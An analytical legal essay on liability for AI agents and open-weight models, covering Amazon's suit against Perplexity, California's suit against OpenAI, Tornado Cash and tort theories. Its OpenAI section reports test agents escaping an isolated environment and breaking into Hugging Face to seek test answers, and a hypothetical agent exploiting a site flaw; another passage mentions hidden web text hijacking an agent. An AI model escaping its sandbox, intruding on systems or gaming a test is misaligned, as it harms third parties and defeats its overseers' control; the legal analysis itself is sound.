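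Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In that case the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook on its customers' behalf after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the customers had consented.

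The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that "whoever" refers to people and companies. The Assistant, "however advanced", was "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one accessing Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, the court had focused on whether the access was authorized and assumed, with little analysis, that the company was the one gaining access.

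Smith also invoked the rule of lenity, which favours defendants when a criminal law is ambiguous. If using the Assistant against Amazon's wishes were hacking, ordinary shoppers could be criminals. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but the provision Amazon cited applies only to a person who causes the unauthorized access.

The Assistant is not a person, but a court can still ask who was using it, as it could with a crowbar. Maria decides that she wants ink, while Perplexity's servers work out each step towards buying it. *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and had left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator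 is responsible.

The panel's answer depended on the route the requests took. That test is clear, but a company can satisfy it by rearranging its software without giving up much practical control. If the Assistant had run in a browser on Perplexity's own servers, it could have taken the same steps for the same shopper, but Perplexity's case would have been much closer to *Power Ventures*.

The ruling is more convincing when applied to the developer of a framework such as OpenClaw, who neither contacts the website nor chooses any of the agent's steps. But it is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes Smith as writing that the court did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law.

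### Amazon's turn to contract law

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the decision (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. If evidence showed that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon directly, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

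Smith had noted in a footnote that Amazon could still control access to its site through its terms of service. An earlier case shows that this can work. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn's website was not access "without authorization". But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

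Amazon is using its terms against other agents too. In September it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that access by an unauthorized agent violated the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords.

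Contract claims mostly put the risk on users. Maria agreed to Amazon's terms when she opened an account, so Amazon can close the account if she sends an agent. The framework's developer may never have agreed to anything. Amazon could accuse the developer of inducing her to break the contract, but it would generally have to show that the developer knew of the contract and intended to cause the breach. Someone who publishes a general-purpose browser tool would have a good defence, but someone who advertises a skill for getting around Amazon's block would not.

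### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Amazon's case concerned an agent doing what its users wanted. Suppose instead that Maria asks her agent to download her old invoices from a supplier's website, and the agent finds a flaw in the site and downloads other customers' invoices too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files. The other customers' invoices are off limits to Maria, so downloading them was some kind of intrusion.

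It is hard to say who committed the crime. The CFAA requires intentional access, and Maria did not intend to see anyone else's invoices, nor did the framework's author or the company that trained the model. If the agent is only a tool, it cannot commit the crime either. There may be no one who did, although the supplier could still sue someone for carelessness.

Maria would lose that defence if she noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue. Deliberately vague instructions would not protect her either. If she told the agent to get a competitor's price list and added that she did not want to know how, a jury could well infer that she intended a break-in. But if an outsider hides text in a web page that tricks the agent into sending him Maria's files, he is the intruder, because he has used her agent as his own tool.

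The law of agency does not readily fill this gap, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and rules out a program being a legal agent.

The answer is fairly simple in contract law. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a binding contract that no human reviewed. If a user's agent orders 40 ink cartridges instead of four, the user may have to pay for them unless the shop allows a cancellation.

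For injuries, courts could borrow the rule that makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work. That can include acts the employer had forbidden. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway and caused an accident, and the company had to pay because he was still doing his job.

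Under that rule, Maria would be liable for the downloaded invoices even if she had been careful, because the agent was carrying out the task she gave it. This would encourage users to supervise their agents and would at least give victims someone to sue. But an employer can train its staff and spread the cost of accidents over a whole business, which a person who installs a free program to buy ink can't do. The rule is easier to justify for a company that runs thousands of agents for profit.

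Neither approach points to the framework's author. Maria resembles the employer because she gives the instructions and gets the benefit. If the agent is instead treated as an instrument, it is hers. A victim suing the author would need to find fault with something the author did, such as shipping the framework with default permissions that let an agent run any command without asking.

### California's suit against OpenAI

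The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. OpenAI had told them to hack as part of a test. But as KQED points out, OpenAI had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company. According to OpenAI, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

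He makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law through unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading the public about safety. The second is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI as replying that it takes the problem seriously and that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

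Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, which may be part of what makes them attractive. The nonprofit that sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law has a harder task, because the main offences under that law require a person to act knowingly. The nonprofit can argue that OpenAI was the user as well as the developer, so the access was OpenAI's under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. But OpenAI can answer that it did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

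Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. OpenAI faces a greater risk from his requests that it surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under a court order.

OpenAI was running these agents on its own computers, so it could have isolated them better, watched them more closely or switched them off. The suit is therefore about an operator's conduct, and a win for California would not show that a framework's publisher is liable when a stranger's agent does the same thing.

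The nuisance claim is the part most likely to affect publishers later, because nuisance does not always require continuing control. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, though they no longer controlled the paint. But the court required proof that the companies had known of the danger when they promoted that use. A framework's author who knew only that some users might be reckless would be much harder to sue on that theory.

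### Claims against a framework's author

Nobody seems to have brought a prominent suit against an open-source author over what a user's agent did, and there are practical reasons for that. The user is often easier to blame, and a company that hosts the agent or the model usually has more money. A victim may also struggle to show that the framework contributed anything that the model and the user's instructions did not.

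Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG suggests how such a suit could succeed. RMG's software helped ticket brokers buy seats faster than ordinary customers could. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman says he understands that the brokers ran the software themselves, but that RMG gave them continuing help, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block.

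Goldman asks whether, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon case, Ticketmaster should have been able to sue only the brokers. He suggests that the decisions might be consistent if a supplier becomes the legally relevant actor once it helps its users enough, but he warns that nobody can yet tell how much help is enough. RMG probably gave far more than that, since it was helping brokers evade one company's defences. Releasing an update to a general framework for all its users is much more ordinary, even if some of them run agents that break a website's rules.

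## Which facts decided the software cases, and how do they apply to AI releases?

In most of the software cases, liability depended on what the developer could still control, or on evidence that the developer wanted people to break the law. Courts can consider the same kinds of facts when someone releases an AI model. But the mixer and betting cases also depended on laws that require a licence to move money or run an exchange, and most AI developers don't need a licence to release a model.

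### How much each fact mattered

The table matches eight facts with the case in which each mattered most.

| Fact | Leading case | How firm the point is | Closest equivalent in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing control | *Van Loon*: OFAC could not block contracts that nobody could change | Firm, but only for sanctions and only in three states. Lack of control did not save the companies in *Grokster* | Full control of a hosted model, almost none over downloaded weights |
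| Custody | *Storm*: transmitting money does not require control of it | Weak: a trial judge's reading, which Storm could appeal | A service whose agent holds customers' money |
| Front end | Polymarket: bettors needed the company's website to know what each bet was about | Weak: a settlement that no court tested | A chatbot website or paid access to a model |
| Income from use | *Grokster*: the companies earned more as people used their software more | Supporting evidence only | Subscriptions, or a share of add-on sales |
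| Specific knowledge of crime | *Risley*: Uniswap's developers did not know about the particular frauds | Moderate: a trial ruling, but in line with the Supreme Court's in *Taamneh* | Abuse reports and account records |
| Marketing | *Grokster*: the companies courted people known to want infringing copies | Firm in copyright law | Advertising a model to hackers or fraudsters |
| Share of lawful use | *Sony*: the video recorder had substantial lawful uses | Firm in copyright law, though the Court set no minimum percentage | High for a general model, perhaps low for a specialised copy |
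| Parts built for misuse | *Nazemian*: NVIDIA's scripts allegedly had no use except to speed up infringement | Weak: the judge had to assume the allegations were true | Scripts, fine-tuned copies and add-ons |

The firm points in the table come from sanctions and copyright law, so a court would not have to follow them in a case about fraud or hacking. Storm's prosecutors have argued that the Supreme Court's copyright rulings do not limit a conspiracy charge. The table is also less useful to a developer in the Netherlands, where a court convicted Pertsev for knowingly accepting the risk of money laundering.

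### Control after release

A developer who publishes weights is in much the same position as Tornado Cash's founders after they gave up control of the pools. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that there is no "undo" function if a released model does serious harm. Even finding the copies can be hard. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into products without disclosing where it came from.

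The comparison helps AI developers less when the complaint concerns what they did before release. The pools follow a short set of rules, and their developers knew what any valid instruction would do. A model's abilities depend on training data and safeguards that the developer chose, and the developer may not know all of those abilities at release. Those choices would be central to a negligence suit, and losing control of the model later would not excuse them.

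A hosted model resembles Tornado Cash's website in that most people reach the software through it and its owner can shut it down. But the owner of a hosted model has more control than Storm had, because shutting it down stops the model, whereas Tornado Cash's pools kept working without the website.

That can happen quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An order to a developer could not disable weights that people had already downloaded.

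Developers can also regain some control after publishing. If a program updates automatically, its developer can change what it does on other people's computers. Releasing a second version of a model does not restore any control, because people can keep using the first. Developers who sell support have regular contact with particular customers and may learn what they are doing. Whoever runs an add-on store decides what stays in it.

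More control does not always bring more liability. *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, reads *Cox* as protecting online services even when they could monitor their customers. It predicts that the ruling will help AI developers whose users decide on their own to infringe copyright. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that Cox's warnings and enforcement helped show that the company did not want its customers to infringe. Developers who publish model weights cannot suspend users, so their evidence of good intentions has to come mostly from before the release.

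### Money, knowledge and purpose

Few AI developers hold money for their users, so custody will matter mainly for agents. Suppose a company runs an agent that pays people's bills. If customers first deposit money with the company, it probably needs to register as a money transmitter. If the agent sends payments from wallets that only the customers control, FinCEN's 2019 guidance suggests the company does not need to register. But under Judge Failla's reading of Section 1960, a prosecutor could still argue that the company transfers money even though it never holds it. This is probably the most direct way Storm's conviction could affect an AI developer.

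Income from use is weak evidence of a criminal purpose, because almost any company that charges for an AI model earns more when people use it more, whatever they use it for. Payments from a customer the company knows to be a fraudster are much stronger evidence.

A company that hosts a model can keep records of what its users ask, so it may learn much more about particular crimes than Uniswap's developers could. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* suggests that companies whose models run inside other firms' products may compare themselves to Cox and argue that they have little view of the end users. A publisher of weights usually knows only that some users will be criminals, and such general knowledge was not enough for liability in *Taamneh*.

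General-purpose models have many lawful uses, which will usually favour their developers. Security tools are harder to assess. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to find flaws. The tool ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

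A bank's security staff could use the same tool, so a court could infer little about what its developers wanted from its abilities alone. The court would learn more from where they advertised the tool and whether they added anything that only a thief would need.

### Published comparisons

Detailed comparisons between mixer developers and AI developers seem rare, but Storm has made one. On 14 August 2026 he cited reporting that North Korean IT workers used ChatGPT for writing and coding, and preferred Google's Gemini for forging documents. He asked whether Google and OpenAI were therefore enabling crime, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Tornado Cash Co-Founder Roman Storm Challenges Google and OpenAI Over DOJ Logic*. He called the idea of jailing their founders absurd and argued that prosecutors had used the same logic against him.

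Storm is right that knowing about such misuse should not by itself make a company a criminal. But he leaves out the Section 1960 charge, on which the jury convicted him. A chatbot that helps someone write code does not transmit money, and Section 1960 has no equivalent for running a chatbot. His comparison works better for the sanctions charge, on which the jury deadlocked. On that charge, the AI companies may even be in a weaker position than Storm, because they can close a North Korean worker's account and he could not close a pool.

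Crowdfund Insider also reports the opposing view, that developers cross a legal line if they design and promote a service while clearly aware of substantial criminal use. This view describes the prosecution's case against Storm better than his phrase "neutral tool" does. Under it, OpenAI and Google would not cross that line merely because some of their many users are criminals.

Others reject the broader comparison between AI models and ordinary open-source software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that people should not expect the benefits of open-source software to carry over smoothly to the most advanced models. Rozenshtein's similar objection about free speech is that people cannot read weights as they read source code. Neither objection settles who should pay for harm, but both weaken any argument that the usual freedom to publish code simply extends to weights.

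### Could the Treasury block model weights?

On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs that their makers had stolen from American companies. If they had, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them" (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The accusation concerns distillation, training one model on another's answers.

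*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Commerce Department's Entity List over distillation. Zhipu, one such developer, was already on the list, but being listed restricts exports to a company and does not stop Americans from using what it publishes.

Bessent was threatening the companies, which would be much easier to sanction than the weights. OFAC can list a foreign company without deciding whether weights are property, and Americans could then no longer pay for the company's hosted models or sign contracts with it. It is less clear whether Americans who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. To block those copies, the Treasury would have to show that they are property and that the listed company has an interest in them.

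In *Van Loon*, Willett treated property as something a person can own, usually with a right to exclude others. The immutable pools had no owner. A downloaded copy of published weights is fairly clearly property, and it usually belongs to the person who downloaded it, who can delete the file, alter it or keep everyone else away from it. The analogy between weights and the pools is therefore weakest on ownership, although the developer of published weights can no longer keep anyone from using them.

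The dispute would therefore be about the company's interest in the copy, an issue Willett left open. A Chinese developer has a much closer connection to its own model than North Korea had to Tornado Cash. Willett noted that the Treasury never claimed that North Korea produced, owned or controlled the mixer.

The Treasury would probably rely on copyright. Willett accepted that copyrights are property because someone owns the right to their protection, even though they are intangible. But it is unclear whether American copyright law protects weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that a work needs a human author. A computer calculates the weights during training, though the developer's engineers choose the data and methods, so the Treasury could argue that the weights have human authors.

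Even a valid copyright would not make the developer the owner of every copy, just as a novelist does not own the books on other people's shelves. But IEEPA covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest", which is broader than ownership, so the licence terms could matter. A company that releases its weights for any use and asks for nothing in return keeps very little interest in them.

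According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If an American company owed royalties under such an agreement, the Treasury could block the payments and could more easily argue that the developer still had an interest in the customer's copy. American companies worried about sanctions would have good reason to prefer models without these conditions.

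IEEPA's exemption for informational materials is another obstacle for the Treasury. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a customer challenging the June order against Anthropic has already invoked the exemption. Finished weights fit it better than a hosted model does, because OFAC applies it only to material that already exists, and a hosted model writes a new answer to each request. A court would still have to accept that weights are information.

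Sanctions on the weights might also be hard to enforce. Uko (2026) makes the same point about an outright ban in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Both measures would be difficult to apply to downloaded copies. However, large American companies would probably comply, so the Treasury could reduce lawful business use much more easily than criminal use.

### The licence that most AI developers do not need

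Prosecutors and the CFTC could rely on a licensing law in these cases, which is the largest difference from most AI releases. Under such a law, the government has to prove that the defendant did the regulated activity, but it may not have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to commit a crime.

Storm's case was partly an exception, since the remaining licensing charge required proof that he knew the money was criminal. A Blockworks opinion article therefore overstates the charge by describing non-custodial code as an offence if "anyone" uses it illicitly. Even with proof of knowledge, the charge applies only to a money transmitting business.

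Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advised developers and operators of mixers to seek legal advice on whether they were money transmitting businesses and how to get a licence. Most AI developers have no comparable licence to apply for.

The US government has come closest to licensing models through export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of weights for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

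The June 2026 order against Anthropic was different because it covered people who only used a hosted model. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Three days later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The order applied to only one company, and anyone citing it as a precedent should check how the lawsuit ended.

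Export rules also exclude widely disseminated software, as Harvard Law Review explains. If that exclusion covers weights, a developer could avoid a licence requirement by publishing a model, even though publishing makes the model harder to control. *Van Loon* created a similar incentive for cryptocurrency developers to make their contracts immutable.

Suppose Congress instead required a licence to "make available" any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Prosecutors could charge someone who released such a model without a licence even if nobody had misused it. Marketing, knowledge of crime and the share of lawful use would matter much less. Courts would have to decide who makes a model available. The developer clearly does, a hobbyist who reposts a copy probably does, and a repository that stores the file might. Storm's case raises a similar question about who transferred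 the money.

The conditions of the licence would matter just as much. If it required developers to identify their users and stop misuse, a company that hosts its model could comply, but one that publishes the weights could not. The licence would in practice ban publishing weights above the threshold, and developers would probably challenge it as a prior restraint on speech. The licence would also not affect copies that people already had.

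### Three invented releases

Leila, a student, fine-tunes a small model to find security flaws in websites. She posts the weights for free and recommends that people use it to test their own sites. A stranger uses the model to break into an online shop.

A company publishes the weights of a general-purpose model and sells access to a hosted version for $20 a month. A gang uses a downloaded copy and 40 paid accounts to write scam emails.

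An open-source project publishes an agent framework and runs a store with 5,000 add-ons, keeping 10% of each sale. A stranger uploads an add-on that builds fake bank websites to collect passwords, and sells 300 copies at $50 each.

| Fact | Leila's model | The company's model | The framework and its store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing control | None | Over the paid accounts, but not the downloaded copy | Over the store, but not the copies sold |
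| Custody | None | None | None |
| Front end | None | The hosted version | The store |
| Income from the criminal use | None | $800 a month | $1,500 |
| Specific knowledge of crime | None | None at first | None at first |
| Marketing | For testing one's own website | For general use | For general use |
| Lawful use | Probably common, but hard to measure | Nearly all | Nearly all of the framework, but none of the add-on |
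| Parts built for misuse | None | None | The add-on |

Leila would probably not be criminally liable in the United States, because she neither joined the break-in nor wanted it to happen. The shop could sue her for negligence, but the claim would be weak if the thief could have used another free tool. Her legal risk would increase most if she had advertised the model on a hacking forum as a way to rob shops. Even with identical weights, she would then resemble the author of NanoCore, who promoted his program to hackers and pleaded guilty to aiding their intrusions.

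The company faces little legal risk from the downloaded copy unless it was careless in publishing the weights. It could have closed the 40 accounts, but it did not know about them and gave the gang no special help. If its subscriptions bring in $10 million a month, the gang pays 0.008% of that, which is weak evidence that the company wanted the gang's business.

A bank might then report the accounts to the company. Ignoring the report would make the company look worse, but after *Taamneh* and *Cox*, continuing to serve a known wrongdoer does not automatically make a supplier an accomplice. The customer's identity could matter more. If the accounts belonged to North Korea's Lazarus Group, the company would be providing a service to a sanctioned customer, and OFAC can impose civil penalties for that without proving that the company knew. A criminal charge would still require wilfulness. If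 the group had only downloaded the weights, the risk would be much lower because the company would not have dealt with it.

The developer of the password-stealing add-on faces a serious risk of liability under almost any legal theory. The project that runs the store has a good defence as long as it does not know what the add-on does. In a civil suit, it could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for content that users post. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this law barred most of the claims over a fake cryptocurrency wallet in Apple's app store.

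A report from a bank would change the project's position far more than the company's, because the company's service has many lawful uses and the add-on has none. If the project read the report, understood it and kept selling the add-on, prosecutors could accuse it of knowingly supplying a tool for fraud and taking a share of the price. The framework's lawful uses would help little under the approach in *Nazemian*, and Section 230 does not apply to federal crimes. The project could protect itself fairly well by removing the add-on promptly, although the 300 buyers would still have their copies.

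## Should developers of general-purpose software pay for its misuse?

Supporters of liability argue that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than victims can, and that giving software away does not excuse carelessness. Opponents answer that developers cannot control how strangers use their software, and that many would stop publishing useful tools if they were liable. Studies of the Tornado Cash sanctions show that legal risk can drive away users, but the evidence that it drives away programmers is much weaker.

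### Does generosity earn an exemption?

The law professor Choi argues that people who want to exempt open-source AI from liability are reviving charitable immunity. Under this old American doctrine, a charitable hospital could carelessly injure a patient and owe nothing, partly because donors had given their money for good works and not for damages. In 1942 a federal appeals court rejected the doctrine in a case about a nurse hit by a hospital's swinging door, and most states later dropped or limited it. Choi thinks donated code shouldn't be exempt either, because its public benefits don't remove the usual reasons for requiring care.

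Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, derives a liability rule for code by comparing it to donated food and blood. The law encourages both kinds of donation without fully exempting donors from liability. Since 1996, for example, a federal statute has protected people who donate food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent. Choi would similarly hold donors of code liable only for gross negligence or for falling below professional standards, and would exempt purely academic publication. He says the same principles extend to open-weight models.

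Under a gross negligence rule, a student who overlooks a bug would probably owe no damages, but a company that publishes a model after its own testers warn that it can help someone make a pathogen might owe a great deal.

The comparison with food works best for defective code. Spoiled food hurts the person who eats it without a criminal being involved, but Tornado Cash's pools worked as their developers intended. Choi's argument removes a possible defence for developers, but a victim of misuse would still have to show that publishing the software was careless.

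American law also treats unpaid individuals more leniently than organizations. A 1997 federal statute protects nonprofit volunteers from most claims for ordinary negligence, while the nonprofit itself stays liable. This fits Choi's higher threshold for hobbyists, but it is a poor argument for applying the same threshold to a large company that gives away a model to attract customers.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

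The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Suppose a developer could spend $200,000 to keep instructions for attacking hospital software out of a model's training data, while equally good protection would cost 1,000 hospitals $5,000 each, or $5 million in total. Making the developer pay for attacks would encourage it to take the cheaper precaution.

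The answer changes if criminals can learn the same attack from another model, because the hospitals would then need the protection anyway. So the principle doesn't always favour suing developers, and a court applying it would need to know a lot about the alternatives.

Some people conclude that only the criminal should pay, because the criminal could have prevented the harm at no expense by not committing the crime. They also argue on moral grounds that someone who freely decides to rob a hospital is responsible for that choice, and that it seems unfair to make a stranger pay for it.

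But more than one person can be responsible for the same harm. If a landlord ignores a broken front-door lock after several burglaries, a court can make the landlord compensate the next victim without excusing the burglar. Victims sue developers because the criminal may be impossible to find or have no money, but this does not show that a careful developer has done anything wrong.

A developer of open-source deepfake software, quoted by Stack Overflow (2022), said "I cannot stop people" from using the software in objectionable ways. The developers did refuse to help people who were making pornography without the subjects' consent, and banned them from their forums. It would be unreasonable to require these developers to monitor every copy, but reasonable to expect them not to help someone they know is abusing a real person.

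### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can cause serious harm no matter how careful people are.

The comparison between AI and explosives can extend to misuse. In 1978 Alaska's highest court held companies strictly liable after thieves blew up stored explosives to hide a theft. But courts would still have to decide whether AI development is uncommon enough for strict liability, since few companies train the most advanced models while many people use them.

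Strict liability is hardest to defend for models that developers give away. Suppose a free model brings the public $50 million in benefits and causes $10 million in expected harm through misuse, while its developer earns nothing. Publishing it is worth $40 million to society, yet under strict liability the developer should expect to lose $10 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay nothing. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it accounts better for benefits to other people, according to a summary in The ALI Adviser. A government could instead keep strict liability and subsidize useful free models, but it would have to estimate their benefits.

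Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay, so ordinary damages cannot fully deter them. A proposal by Weil, published by the Institute for Law & AI, would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. In a simplified version, the developer would pay an extra *c* × *L* ÷ *n* after the smaller accident, where *c* is the chance of the disaster, *L* is its cost and *n* is the chance of the smaller accident.

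If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, its expected cost is $100 million. If the smaller accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the extra payment is $10 billion, so the developer's expected charge is also $100 million.

The calculation depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the payment could be $100 billion or $1 billion, a difficulty Weil acknowledges. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the disaster much less likely. In a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil replies that the extra damages should apply only to the extent that precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

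Weil also wants compulsory insurance, because a company that cannot pay $10 billion has little reason to fear owing it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version in which the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. American nuclear operators already have to buy insurance and contribute when an accident at another plant exceeds that plant's coverage, although federal law caps their total liability.

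*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) argues that insurance without liability would probably not make companies bear the costs they create. An insurer covers what its customer would otherwise owe, so a company that nobody can sue has little to insure.

Insurers may also refuse to cover risks they cannot price. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the richest AI companies might be able to cover their own losses while newer competitors could not. Compulsory insurance would make the problem worse, because a university lab without a policy could not publish. Requiring insurance only for models above a high danger threshold would avoid much of this, provided regulators can measure the danger.

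### What open models are worth

Nobel and colleagues write that open releases let researchers check a model independently and start-ups build on it, but that large companies can also use openness to entrench their power, and foreign rivals can save years of work. The benefits are therefore a reason to ask what a particular release adds, not to grant a general exemption from liability.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that making developers liable for other people's misuse or modifications would discourage them from releasing advanced open models. It lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the states where lawmakers have tried to create or expand such liability. Legal costs would also be harder for smaller developers to bear. A $2 million safety audit is a minor expense for a company that spends $1 billion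 training a model, but it could end a university project.

CDT (2024) warned against basing broad rules for open models on speculative risks. This is a good objection to banning a whole category of releases, but it is less persuasive against negligence claims, in which a victim has already suffered harm and has to prove what caused it.

### What happened to Tornado Cash after the sanctions

The pools kept working after the August 2022 listing, which makes it an unusual test of how people respond to legal risk. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) compares average weekly activity in the four ether pools before and after the listing, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

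| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy (2022)* reports that 230 withdrawers took 48,900 ETH out of the mixer on the day of the listing. But from the next day to 1 October, 487 addresses deposited about 47,057 ETH, and only 75 of them had used the mixer before. The other 412 may not all belong to new users, since one person can have many addresses.

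The Zurich study *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* followed Tornado Cash on three blockchains until June 2025. It found that activity fell by more than 90% within a month on all three and did not recover after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Some of its other figures are doubtful. Its average of more than 3,800 weekly deposits on Ethereum before the sanctions implies over 500,000 deposits from January 2020 until the sanctions, but its total through 2025 is only about 202,000.

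The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. The Zurich study reports that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But its totals for deposits and withdrawals imply that they still held about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, down from a little over 200,000 ETH before the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more ether on average after the listing than before. So the mixer had far fewer transactions, but its remaining users could still hide their funds among many other deposits.

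Activity dropped so suddenly in the week of the listing that the sanctions, and the closure of the website that followed, probably caused most of the decline. But the crash in cryptocurrency prices earlier in 2022 may also have contributed, and the Zurich researchers had no similar mixer unaffected by the sanctions to use as a comparison.

Lawful users seem to have been more likely to leave Tornado Cash. Cambridge Judge Business School found that the share of depositors whose money came from centralized exchanges, which usually check identities, fell from about 14% to under 3%. Another study it cites found that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025. Average daily use of all Ethereum privacy protocols fell by 48%, so other tools did not fully replace Tornado Cash.

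Some people moved to Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of suspect addresses. Its share of Ethereum mixer transactions grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. This suggests that many people will accept some screening in return for privacy, although they must trust whoever keeps the lists.

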